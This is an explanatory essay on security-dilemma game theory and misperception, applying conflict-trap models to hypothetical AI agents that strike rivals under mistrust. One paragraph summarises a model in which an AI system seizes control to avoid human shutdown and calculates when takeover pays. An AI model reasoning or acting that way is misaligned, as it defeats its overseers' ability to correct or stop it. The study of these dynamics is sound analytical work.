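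Disagreements about the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, are often about which of these games the race is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race between states is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, because the technology is so dangerous that both states would do better to cooperate. This argument holds only if the governments believe in the danger. A government confident that it can control such a system may prefer winning the race to a mutual halt, and it will then act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its confidence is misplaced.

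### How much mistrust peace can survive

Let *m* be a player's mistrust, the probability it gives to the other side being an expansionist. Suppose that the other side, if it is a security seeker, will act peacefully. The player can then compare its two options:

- Acting peacefully is worth (1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × (−*l*).
- Striking is worth (1 − *m*) × *g* + *m* × 0.

Peace is the better choice when (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) is at least as large as *m* × *l*. The left side is what the player would throw away by striking a peaceful rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is peaceful. The right side is what it would lose by trusting an expansionist, weighted in the same way. Rearranging gives the highest mistrust at which a security seeker will still keep the peace:

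*m* ≤ 1 / (1 + *l* / (1 − *g*))

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the threshold is one third. At 20% mistrust, acting peacefully is worth 0.6 and striking 0.4, so the player holds back. At 40%, acting peacefully is worth 0.2 and striking 0.3, so the player strikes, even though it still thinks the other side is probably peaceful and would much rather have peace.

The threshold moves a long way with the payoffs.

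| *g* (striking a peaceful rival) | *l* (loss from being struck) | Highest mistrust compatible with peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9% |

An AI system with thousands of copies belongs near the top of the table, while one with a single off switch belongs further down. If *l* were zero, nobody would need to strike out of fear. Kydd also had to give an advantage to the side that attacks first, because otherwise two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

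Both sides have to pass this test. Suppose everyone knows that Alder's agent is a security seeker, but Alder's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Birch's is an expansionist. That is over the threshold, so Alder's agent will strike. Birch's agent knows this, so it strikes too, even though it knows Alder's agent is a security seeker. In 1950 Acheson was confident that the Chinese knew America meant them no harm. Even if he had been right, that would have been poor protection as long as the Americans did not trust the Chinese.

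Passing the test does not guarantee peace. If each player expects the other to strike, both will, even with no mistrust at all, and neither can do better by holding back alone. Low mistrust makes peace possible, but each player must also expect the other to hold back.

The model takes the level of mistrust as given, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that mistrust often comes from past conflict. They cite research which found that exposure to ethnic fighting in Uganda in the early 2000s lowered people's trust in others, and that members of African ethnic groups which slave traders raided heavily are less trusting today. Two AI agents that have just met have no such history, so their initial level of mistrust would have to come from elsewhere, such as their training or their owners' instructions.

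### When one side moves first

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a version in which the players take turns. Alder's agent acts, and Birch's agent looks at its logs and then responds. A hostile move always looks hostile in the logs, but a peaceful move also looks hostile with probability π. If the log looks peaceful, Birch's agent can therefore be certain that Alder's agent is a security seeker, because an expansionist would have struck.

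Suppose the log looks hostile, mistrust was 20% beforehand, and security seekers in Alder's position act peacefully. Out of 1,000 agents like Alder's, 200 are expansionists, and all of them produce a hostile-looking log. The other 800 are security seekers. If π is 0.1, 80 of them produce such a log by accident. Of the 280 hostile-looking logs, 200 come from expansionists, so the mistrust of Birch's agent should rise to 71%. If π is 0.01, only eight security seekers produce a hostile-looking log, and mistrust should rise to 96%.

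Better logs make a false alarm worse for the agent that sets it off. When errors are common, Birch's agent can plausibly explain the alarm as an error, but when they are rare it can't. Better logs also produce fewer false alarms, eight instead of 80, so security seekers as a group are still better off.

Both figures are far above one third. At 71%, Birch's agent expects about −0.43 from holding back and about 0.14 from striking, so it strikes. In 80 cases out of 800, it strikes a neighbour that did nothing wrong.

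Alder's agent knows this could happen and has to decide whether to risk a peaceful move. With π at 0.1 and its mistrust of Birch at 20%, a peaceful move is worth 0.44. A hostile move is worth 0, because Birch's agent would recognise it and fight back. In the simultaneous game, Alder's agent might catch a peaceful neighbour off guard and collect *g*, but here it can't. Taking turns therefore makes peace more stable when errors are rare. At π = 0.1, Alder's agent will open peacefully even if its mistrust of Birch is as high as 44%. Taking turns also removes conflict caused only by the expectation of conflict, because Alder's agent can make a peaceful move and Birch's agent will usually recognise it as peaceful.

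Frequent errors reverse this. With these payoffs and 20% mistrust on both sides, Alder's agent opens peacefully if π is below 37.5%. Between 37.5% and 50%, it expects to be misread so often that it strikes at once, and conflict is the only equilibrium. Above 50%, a hostile-looking log is such weak evidence of hostility that Birch's agent can reasonably ignore it, and peace becomes possible again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with emphasising that signals of middling quality can be the worst kind. Slightly improving very bad logs could therefore make conflict more likely.

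### How often two security seekers fight

Kydd returned to the subject in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He concluded, in a line Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, that spirals between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. He applied the argument to the early Cold War, which he saw as a contest between a security-seeking United States and a suspicious, possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

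This is consistent with his 1997 argument, as the example from Alder and Birch shows. When π is 0.1, 80 of the 280 hostile-looking logs come from security seekers, or 29%. When π is 0.01, 8 of 208 do, or 4%. A rational observer becomes very suspicious after an alarm because most alarms are genuine; otherwise it would have learned to discount them.

The claim requires states to learn something about each other before they fight. In the simultaneous game they learn nothing, and every pair fights when mistrust is 40% on both sides. If that level of mistrust is accurate, 36% of those fights are between two security seekers, which is not a small share.

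The starting estimate also has to be about right. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that their results hold whether *m* is the true probability or only what the other side believes, but the share of needless conflicts depends on the true probability. Suppose Birch's agent starts at 20% when only 2% of agents like Alder's are expansionists. With π at 0.1, there will be 20 genuine alarms and 98 false ones in every thousand cases. Birch's agent will think each alarm is 71% likely to be genuine, but about five in six will be false, even though the agent reasons correctly from its starting estimate.

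Acemoglu and Wolitzky also object that the claim need not hold when the same two players meet repeatedly, because one error can then do lasting harm.

### More than two types of rival

So far, rivals have been either expansionists or security seekers who are all alike. In Kydd's game, security seekers therefore have no reason to arm if expansionists are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström allowed for every degree of nervousness in between, and found that even a tiny chance of meeting an expansionist can then make an arms race certain.

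As a simplified example, imagine a hundred equally likely kinds of government. One is expansionist and arms no matter what. The other ninety-nine are security seekers, so mistrust is 1%. The most nervous security seeker arms if it sees at least a 1% chance that its rival will, the next at 2%, and so on up to the calmest, which arms only at 99%. The 1% chance of facing an expansionist is enough to make the most nervous kind arm. That raises the chance of facing an armed rival to 2%, so the next kind arms too, and the same reasoning continues through to the calmest. Every kind ends up arming, nearly all of them because they expect a slightly more nervous kind to arm.

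The chain stops if any group is not alarmed enough by the groups before it to arm. For example, if the most nervous security seekers armed only when they saw at least a 5% chance that the other side would arm, only the expansionists would arm. Baliga and Sjöström therefore prove their result only under a condition on how the types are spread out, which requires a good deal of uncertainty about how strongly the other side feels. In their 2009 article, they add that a similar chain can lead to peace. If some rivals would stay peaceful whatever happened, they reassure the calmer security seekers, who in turn reassure others.

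Talking can break the chain, even when nothing holds the speakers to their word. Baliga and Sjöström explain this with three types:

- A very tough government will arm whatever it hears.
- A normal government will arm only if it is almost sure that its rival will.
- A fairly tough government, in the middle, wants to do whatever its rival does.

The very tough and the normal governments both say they are doves, because they mainly want to keep the rival from arming. The fairly tough government cares most about not being caught unprepared, so it says it is a hawk. This makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty about what the rival will do. The messages are informative because they differ between types of government, and if expansionists are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

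In a prisoner's dilemma the same conversation would be useless, because each side wants to strike no matter what it hears. Talk also does not expose an expansionist government, which says the same thing as a normal one. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet but did not intend to respect the limit.

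### Doubts about the game itself

Both versions of the security dilemma above also assume that the players know the payoffs and how much each mistrusts the other. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, drop these assumptions. In their model, two governments are uncertain whether military technology favours the attacker or the defender. They are in an assurance game if it favours the defender and a prisoner's dilemma if it favours the attacker. Each government makes a private estimate, and the estimates differ slightly.

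Suppose the governments measure the defender's advantage on a scale where zero divides the two games. One measures it exactly, and the other's reading can be off by up to one point. A government with a reading above 1 is sure that this is an assurance game. Above 2, it is also sure that its rival is sure, and above 3, it is sure that its rival is sure that it is sure. Each further level of certainty requires a higher reading, so even a reading of 50 does not make it common knowledge that this is an assurance game.

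A government with a reading below −1 knows that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it strikes. A government with a reading just above −1 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival will strike. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, a security seeker holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too, so this government also strikes. The same reasoning then applies to each higher reading in turn. Acharya and Ramsay prove that no government cooperates in any equilibrium, however high its reading and however precise the measurements.

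Few governments have reasoned like this, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the endless regress as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how others see them. The result also requires private estimates. If both governments saw the same reading, and each knew that the other had seen it, the regress could not begin. Talking helps less here than in Baliga and Sjöström's game, and in many of the cases Acharya and Ramsay study it makes no difference.

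### A reasoner without human biases

In the version with turns, Birch's agent has no temper and does not jump to conclusions, but it still attacks 80 harmless neighbours out of 800. An AI system free of human biases would do the same if it faced the same payoffs and read the same logs. It would have some advantages over a frightened person, since its suspicion would stop at 71%, where the person might become certain, and it would remember that its own scans can look like attacks.

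But an unbiased reasoner can start from wrong estimates. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say researchers understand the misperception probability, π, less well than the other quantities in their model, and they speculate that it is higher where actions are hard to observe, as in cyber operations. AI agents would often meet in such settings. If Birch's agent believes π is 0.01 when it is 0.3, it will be 96% sure after an alarm, when it should be about 45% sure.

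People avoid the regress in Acharya and Ramsay's model partly because they stop after a step or two of reasoning about what others think. An AI system that could follow the argument further, and expected its rival to do so, might be less willing to cooperate than a person would be.

Two agents that act at the same time are in the simultaneous game, where expecting an attack is enough to cause one. Their owners could instead make them take turns, with each waiting for a readable record of the other's last move before acting. If the records were reasonably reliable, this would allow peace at higher levels of mistrust, even if neither agent reasoned any better.

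Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a capable AI system and the humans who can switch it off. The system earns a fixed reward at every step while it runs. It can accept a one-time loss of reward to seize control, after which nobody can shut it down. In the paper's example, the system values each step's reward at 99% of the one before, and humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and seizing control is worth 99 steps' reward minus the loss, so the system seizes control unless the loss is more than about 49 steps' reward.

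If the AI system faced no chance of shutdown, staying put would be worth 100 to it, and it would have no reason to attack. By the definition used for states, that makes it a security seeker. Yet Saklakov shows that peace is stable only if the system would be worse off attacking, because humans who foresee an attack will try to shut it down first. He assumes that a takeover always succeeds. A system that had to allow for failure would accept a higher risk of shutdown before attacking.

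## How one misread move can become a lasting conflict

Alder's and Birch's agents deal with each other every day, so a misperception on Monday can still affect what they do on Friday. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this by repeating the game in which players take turns. Alder's agent opens the odd rounds and Birch's opens the even ones. In each round, the other agent reads its log of the opening move and responds.

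The repeated game uses the same numbers as the single game: *g* = 0.5, *l* = 1, 20% mistrust on both sides, and a 10% chance (π = 0.1) that a peaceful opening looks hostile. With these numbers, a security seeker opens peacefully as long as its mistrust is below 44%. Each agent is permanently either a security seeker or an expansionist, and cares only about the current round. For simplicity, the opener never learns how the other side responded. The outcome over many rounds depends on what the agents can see and remember.

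### When both sides can see the misreading

Suppose the two agents, both security seekers, share a record of how each opening looked to the agent that received it. In round 1, Alder's agent opens peacefully, but Birch's agent misreads the move as an attack. The mistrust of Birch's agent rises to 71%, so it attacks when it opens round 2.

Alder's agent can see the misreading in the record. Any agent that had read round 1 that way would strike, whether it was a security seeker or an expansionist, so the strike is not evidence for either type. Alder's agent therefore keeps its mistrust of Birch at 20% and opens round 3 peacefully.

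This time Birch's agent has a 90% chance of reading the move correctly. As in the single game, one peaceful-looking entry proves that Alder's agent is a security seeker. If Birch's agent misreads the move again, its mistrust climbs to 96%, but Alder's agent stays at 20% and tries again in round 5. The chance that Birch's agent misreads all three attempts is one in a thousand. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security seekers in this position eventually settle into peace with probability 1.

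Frequent errors alone do not produce lasting conflict. There must also be a misunderstanding, in which one side does not know how the other perceived its past actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that Jervis wrote at length about misperception but did not discuss this kind of misunderstanding.

### When only the observer knows what it saw

A government can seldom tell whether its neighbour regards its military budget as routine or as a provocation, or whether the neighbour blames a border skirmish on a hot-headed lieutenant or on a change of strategy. Suppose that Alder's and Birch's agents also keep their logs to themselves but remember everything in them. One early misreading then plays out as follows:

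1. Alder's agent opens peacefully. Birch's agent misreads the move, raises its mistrust to 71% and strikes back.
2. Birch's agent opens with a strike, and Alder's agent has to work out why. Out of 1,000 agents like Birch's, 200 are expansionists and would strike anyway. Of the 800 security seekers, 80 misread round 1 and are reacting to it. The other 720 open peacefully, but Alder's agent misreads 72 of those openings. That makes 352 hostile-looking openings, 200 of them from expansionists, so its mistrust rises to 57%.
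3. Since 57% is above 44%, Alder's agent strikes. Birch's agent learns nothing from this, because a security seeker and an expansionist would both strike at this point. Its mistrust stays at 71%.
4. Birch's agent strikes again, Alder's agent stays at 57%, and every later round is the same.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap. Alder's agent allows that Birch's agent may have misread its first move, so its mistrust is 57% rather than 71%. But it isn't confident enough of a misreading to risk another peaceful opening. Once both agents strike regardless of their type, their logs contain no new information about each other's type, so neither has a reason to change its mind.

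Whether two security seekers end up in permanent conflict depends on how Birch's agent reads round 1. If it reads that round correctly, it knows from then on that Alder's agent is a security seeker, and it will open peacefully every time its turn comes. Alder's agent will soon read one of those openings correctly. The chance of permanent conflict is therefore 10%, or 1% if π is 0.01. Lower initial mistrust also helps. If both sides had started below about 13%, the same two bad rounds would have left the mistrust of Alder's agent under 44%, and that agent would have offered peace again in round 3.

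Real adversaries often disagree about who started a conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, as saying that "everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence". They see a similar disagreement in the dispute over Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that China's policy had changed and his own country's had not, while the Chinese defence minister blamed Taiwan and outside forces for changing the status quo. If both sides sincerely believe their own accounts, each will regard its own next step as a reply and the other's as an escalation.

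Acemoglu and Wolitzky also cite a study of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio, whose nationalist programmes were made for Serbs. These villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serbian graffiti. This is good evidence that hearing the other side can feed hostility, but not that the hostility then sustains itself, as the model predicts.

### When each side remembers only the last round

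Most long conflicts end, which a permanent trap can't explain. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) offers an explanation based on forgetting. In its model, each agent knows how the latest opening looked and which round it is in, but not who struck first or when. The agents are like successive generations that inherit a quarrel without a reliable account of its origin.

A single misreading is still enough to start a conflict. But the longer the two sides have been dealing with each other, the more chances they have had to stumble into one, so being in conflict says less and less about the rival. If *m* is the initial mistrust and there have been *n* chances for a misreading, mistrust after a hostile-looking opening is

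*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − (1 − π)ⁿ))

The table applies this with *m* = 20% and π = 0.1. Its last column gives the chance that a round between two security seekers opens with a strike.

| Round | Earlier chances for a misreading | Opener's mistrust if the last opening looked hostile | What the opener then does | Chance of a hostile opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no earlier opening (20%) | offers peace | 0% |
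| 2 | 1 | 71% | strikes | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 57% | strikes | 19% |
| 4 | 3 | 48% | strikes | 27% |
| 5 | 4 | 42% | offers peace | 0% |

In round 5 mistrust has fallen just below 44%, so a security seeker offers peace whatever is in its log. The other side knows this, so a hostile-looking opening in round 5 is strong evidence again, and the count starts over. The agents therefore get a new chance at peace every four rounds. Averaged over the cycle, about 14% of rounds open with a strike, although both agents want peace.

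Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63, 1876, 1884–85, 1895 and 1899–1902. After four quieter decades, they began a far bloodier conflict, known as La Violencia, in 1948. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the way to the power-sharing agreement that ended it in 1957, so a change of heart among moderates can't be the whole explanation. The stop-and-start pattern fits the model well, but the reasons for stopping fit less well. In the model, the two sides stop fighting because they conclude that the war probably started by accident. Jonathan Hartlyn, whose book on Colombian coalition politics Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite, stresses instead that party leaders had learned the value of compromise and were horrified by the violence. Power-sharing also changed what each party stood to lose. Acemoglu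 and Wolitzky say that only serious empirical work can settle whether their mechanism explains such cases.

### Why fewer errors may not mean less conflict

Suppose better logs cut the error rate from 10% to 1%. Conflicts start much less often, but a hostile-looking opening becomes much stronger evidence of hostility. The agents therefore need far more rounds before they can attribute a conflict to an accident, and they get a new chance at peace only every 30 rounds.

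| | π = 0.1 | π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds between guaranteed peace offers | 4 | 30 |
| Rounds that open with a strike | 14% | 13% |
| Rounds in which either side strikes | 23% | 14% |

Cutting errors tenfold barely changes the share of rounds that open with a strike. The drop is larger if the count also includes rounds in which the opener was peaceful and the responder struck by mistake, but it is still far less than tenfold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero as the error rate approaches zero. With these numbers, the share of rounds that open with a strike levels off at about 13%.

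This weakens Kydd's claim that few conflicts are between security seekers, especially as information improves. When π falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of hostile-looking logs that come from security seekers drops from 29% to 4% in the one-shot game, but only from 48% to 36% with one round of memory. The claim still holds in the game with private logs and full memory. There, a misreading in round 1 permanently traps 80 of 800 security seekers in conflict when π is 0.1 and eight when it is 0.01, the same numbers that strike by mistake in the one-shot game.

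Real actors may not restart peace on a fixed timetable, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) also consider players who don't know which round they are in. After a hostile-looking opening, these players offer peace at random, about 24% of the time if the error rate π is 0.1 and 3% if it is 0.01. Strikes then open 24% of rounds at the higher error rate and 25% at the lower one, so better logs make strikes very slightly more common.

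Reducing mistrust works much better. If both agents started at 2% instead of 20%, a hostile-looking opening at π = 0.1 would raise mistrust to only 17%, and no security seeker would strike at all. At π = 0.01 such an opening would raise mistrust more, but only about 1% of rounds would open with a strike. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that international organisations do more good if they reduce mistrust along with errors. These organisations can also help countries recognise each other's misperceptions, which brings the countries closer to the game with a shared record.

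### Players who care about the future

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's players care only about the current round, so they never make a peaceful gesture to improve later rounds. This matters a great deal in the conflict trap. In round 3, at 57% mistrust, a peaceful opening leaves Alder's agent about 0.22 worse off than a strike would, but it has about a one-in-five chance of correcting the original misreading. Each peaceful round yields nearly 1, so two more of them would be enough to justify the attempt, if Birch's agent otherwise behaves as it does in the trap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report a related result from Kydd, who repeated the simultaneous game once and found that security seekers can sometimes start peacefully even when mistrust is too high for peace in a single game.

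They suggest that some leaders get out of traps in this way, either by looking further ahead or by acting in ways that are hard to misread. At the 1995 Rugby World Cup, Nelson Mandela wore the jersey of the South African team, until then a symbol of apartheid, and handed the trophy to its Afrikaner captain, which was hard to interpret as hostile.

Experiments with people also suggest that cooperation can survive private information. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. In one condition, players saw exactly what their partner had done. In the other two, they saw a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Both partners saw both signals in one of these, while in the other each saw only the signal about their partner. People cooperated at similar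 rates in all three conditions. When signals were unreliable, the common cooperative strategies did not punish a single bad signal. However, players were less ready to return to cooperation after punishing when signals were private than when both partners could see them.

The players in this experiment knew that their partner faced the same payoffs, so they had no reason to fear an expansionist. The experiment shows that people who expect to meet again can tolerate noise. The conflict trap also requires suspicion that the other side would attack no matter what.

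Expansionists can also care about the future. A patient one could act peacefully at first, earn the other side's trust and attack later. A peaceful log would then no longer prove peaceful intentions, and the agents with the shared record would lose the certainty that had saved them from lasting conflict.

### Errors in both directions and intentions that change

The assumption that a hostile move never looks peaceful also makes a single peaceful reading so powerful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) found that cycles remain essentially unchanged when hostile moves can also be misread as peaceful. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a similar game with errors in both directions, in which each player remembers only whether the last opponent seemed peaceful. Players in this game cannot restart peace on a schedule, so a conflict between security seekers ends only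 when someone mistakes a hostile move for a peaceful one. On average this takes 10 rounds with a 10% error rate and 100 rounds with a 1% error rate.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also qualify the benefit of shared records. Players can send a costly private message to reassure the other side, which makes conflicts less likely to start. If such messages sometimes leak, everyone can see whether the attempt led to peace. A single success can then establish permanent peace, but a single failure can establish permanent distrust, and for some payoffs both outcomes are possible. This does not contradict the result for Alder and Birch, because Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's record shows only that reconciliation failed, whereas Alder and Birch's shared record also shows that a misreading was the cause.

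If a player's type can change, neither peace nor a conflict trap is sure to last. Correctly identifying a rival as a security seeker last year doesn't prove that it is one now, and evidence from an old attack is just as out of date. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that beliefs would then never settle, even with perfect memory. Governments change after elections, and an AI agent can change in an afternoon if its owner rewrites its prompt or installs a new model.

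### What kind of records AI agents would have

Acemoglu and Wolitzky write about states, parties and ethnic groups, so applying their games to AI agents is an extrapolation. The game with a shared record fits two agents only if the record includes the agents' interpretations of each other's actions. A joint log of network traffic would show Alder's agent that it had scanned Birch's servers, which it already knew. The log would also need to show that Birch's agent had classified the scan as "probable intrusion". Whether the two companies could build and trust such a record is a separate problem.

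Companies normally keep their security logs private, so the conflict trap is the more natural default for agents with complete records. Software can store the first alarm indefinitely, and two agents could go through thousands of rounds before anyone arrives at work. The agents' owners can telephone each other and compare logs, a way out that the model omits.

A language model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent that runs for weeks has to drop or summarise old records. Suppose Birch's agent leaves its successor a note saying only that Alder's agent is hostile. The successor is then much like the players who remember one round. Those players return to peace because they work out how many chances there have been for an accident. A successor that treats the note as established fact would not work this out, and could go on striking indefinitely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) show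 that the cycles continue with any finite memory, though remembering more rounds makes them irregular.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory in language models directly in *The Memory Curse*. Copies of the same model played four games for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. This happened even though the history was accurate and visible to all players, which might have led a reader of Acemoglu and Wolitzky to expect more memory to help. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues think that one stray hostile move provokes retaliation, and that the record of this retaliation stays in the prompt and leads to more. Cooperation largely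 recovered when they replaced the visible history with an invented cooperative one of the same length.

These were fairly small, openly available models, and cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. In the other 10 combinations, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time, however much history they saw. Still, the results suggest that a shared, accurate record is not enough to sustain cooperation if the agents read it mainly as a list of grievances.

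Liu and colleagues also trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from a single game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. The examples mostly ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. If looking ahead was what helped, the same change would also get Alder's agent out of the trap by making a peaceful opening in round 3 worthwhile.

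## Why people read rivals' defensive moves as hostile

The players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's games can end up in a lasting conflict without making any errors of reasoning. Real leaders make errors, and Jervis judged that they overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. He based this on his impression of history and did not count cases. His explanation starts with what leaders believe about themselves.

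### The belief that one's own aims are obvious

Leaders know that other governments' intentions are hard to work out. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis observes that leaders still think their own intentions are clear, especially when they have no plans to expand, so they rarely look at their own actions through a rival's eyes. He writes that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing how its rivals see the world, but the only example he mentions is a British attempt during the Second World War, which had some success.

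Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed that the longer people work on a plan, the clearer it becomes to them and the more they assume that others understand it too. Pride also makes it harder for a leader to admit that a reasonable rival might fear his army, because he would also be admitting that his country can look like an aggressor.

A leader who is sure that a rival knows he is peaceful rules out fear as a reason for anything the rival does. If the rival arms anyway, hostility is the main explanation left. American leaders reasoned this way about China's intervention in Korea.

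The conflict trap shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose the agents at Alder and Birch both start at 10% mistrust, with the same payoffs and 10% error rate as before. Birch's agent misreads Alder's peaceful opening and strikes in round 2. Alder's agent now has to explain the strike, and the result depends on whether it remembers that its own opening may have looked like an attack:

- If it remembers, it reasons that out of 1,000 agents like Birch's, 100 are expansionists, 90 are security seekers reacting to a misreading, and 81 made a peaceful opening that looks hostile in Alder's log. Its mistrust rises to 37%, which is low enough to offer peace again.
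- If it takes for granted that Birch's agent recognised its good intentions, it expects all 900 security seekers to open peacefully and only 90 of those openings to look hostile by accident. Its mistrust rises to 53%, and it strikes.

People find it easier to understand another country's fear when someone else is the cause. In 1950, India understood why American troops near the Yalu alarmed the Chinese. When China attacked India in 1962, Indian leaders saw the attack as unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible. Similarly, Jervis writes that Soviet leaders apparently did not see why their invasion of Afghanistan alarmed the West, and took the Western reaction as part of a hostile plan that the West would have pursued whatever they did.

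### Rivals look more united and deliberate than they are

Another of the 1968 hypotheses, as paraphrased on adambrown.info, is that people see others' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. A government knows that its own ministries quarrel, that its officers sometimes exceed their orders, and that its arms budget may owe more to shipyard jobs than to strategy. Its rivals see only the ships and patrols, which look like parts of a plan. In his 1976 book, Jervis added that leaders exaggerate how much other countries' policies are about them, so they are also likely to assume that the plan is aimed at them.

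During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation. Jervis thinks this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. If they thought President Kennedy had ordered the harassment, their mistake may have helped end the crisis, but it could as easily have convinced them that he wanted a war.

Hostile acts are also easier to notice than friendly ones. A new missile or an occupied province is news for weeks, while a withdrawal or a decision not to build a weapon may go unnoticed. The Soviet Union pulled its troops out of Finland after the Second World War and agreed in 1955 to a treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, but American leaders drew few conclusions from either.

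These habits can leave both sides convinced that they alone are cooperating. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable, and his foreign minister later said that war there could break out at any time. Jervis suggests that the two men may have thought they were keeping a promise to consult about threats to peace. The Americans heard their statements as threats, and when war came in October, they accused Moscow of having given no warning.

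### What the attribution experiments found

Psychologists call people's explanations for behaviour *attributions*. People make an attribution error when they explain an action by the actor's character or motives, although circumstances explain it better. In the classic demonstration, published in 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave American students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by a fellow student for a course. Some essays defended Castro and others criticised him. Jones and Harris told some readers that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the instructor had assigned it. Each reader then estimated the writer's real opinion of Castro on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour).

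| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Knowing that the essay was assigned cut the gap in half, so the readers did take the assignment into account. But an assigned essay is weak evidence of what its writer believes, so the remaining gap looks like an error. A state that arms because its neighbour has armed is in a similar position to the student who was assigned the essay.

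Lee Ross gave the tendency its best-known name, the "fundamental attribution error", in 1977. He and two colleagues demonstrated it with a quiz in which one person made up difficult questions and another tried to answer them. In a Lumen Learning textbook's version, Joe writes the questions and Stan answers one out of five correctly. Students who watched rated Joe as significantly more intelligent, although anyone can seem intelligent by asking about things that only they know.

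The readers of the Castro essays may not have reasoned badly. If every student writes whatever the instructor assigns, and writes it equally well, an essay is no evidence of its writer's views. But if opponents of Castro tend to write weak defences of him, a convincing defence is some evidence of sympathy. Suppose 30% of students sympathise with Castro and all of them would write a convincing defence, but only half of the others could. A reader who finds the essay convincing should then raise the estimated chance that its writer sympathises with him from 30% to 46%. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick made this kind of argument in 1995, pointing out that knowing one cause of an action seldom rules out the others completely. The observers in Kydd's model have to reason about new weapons in the same way.

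### How people explain themselves and others

In the early 1970s, Jones and Richard Nisbett made the broader claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character, a difference now known as the actor-observer asymmetry. An actor pays attention to the circumstances and remembers having behaved differently elsewhere, while an observer pays attention to the actor and usually knows less about the actor's past. In a 1973 study, Nisbett and his colleagues asked male students why they and their best friends had chosen their girlfriends and college subjects. The students put more weight on personal traits when explaining their friends' choices than their own.

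Textbooks treated the asymmetry as established for decades. In 2006 Bertram Malle combined the results of 173 published studies and found an average difference of between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he calculated it. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small. When he corrected for journals' likely preference for positive results, the average was zero. A few supportive studies, including the one about girlfriends, had been famous for years, while many more that found no effect or the opposite effect had gone largely unnoticed.

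The average combined opposite results for negative and positive events. For negative events the asymmetry held, with people blaming their own failures on circumstances and the same failures in others on personal faults. For positive events it reversed, and people took personal credit for their own successes but attributed other people's to circumstances. Malle thought this pattern might reflect a wish to look good rather than a difference in viewpoint.

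When a rival deploys new missiles, its neighbour will tend to blame the rival's character. If the rival offers to remove them, the neighbour will tend to assume that it has run out of money. Jervis noticed the tendency to blame character in politics. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misjudged its motives rather than its situation. He added that scholars, including himself, have the same habit.

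But most of these studies asked individuals about themselves, their friends or strangers, and officials who explain the behaviour of a state may reason differently. Malle also found that the asymmetry was stronger for hypothetical events, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people to imagine an international crisis. His result does not bear directly on Ross's error, because he compared how people explain their own behaviour with how they explain other people's, and two people can explain each other in the same way and both be wrong.

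### The Chinese and American publics

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for the psychology of the security dilemma by running matching survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. They prompted some respondents to consider the situation from the other country's point of view. Answers in both countries fitted the logic of the security dilemma, and the pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

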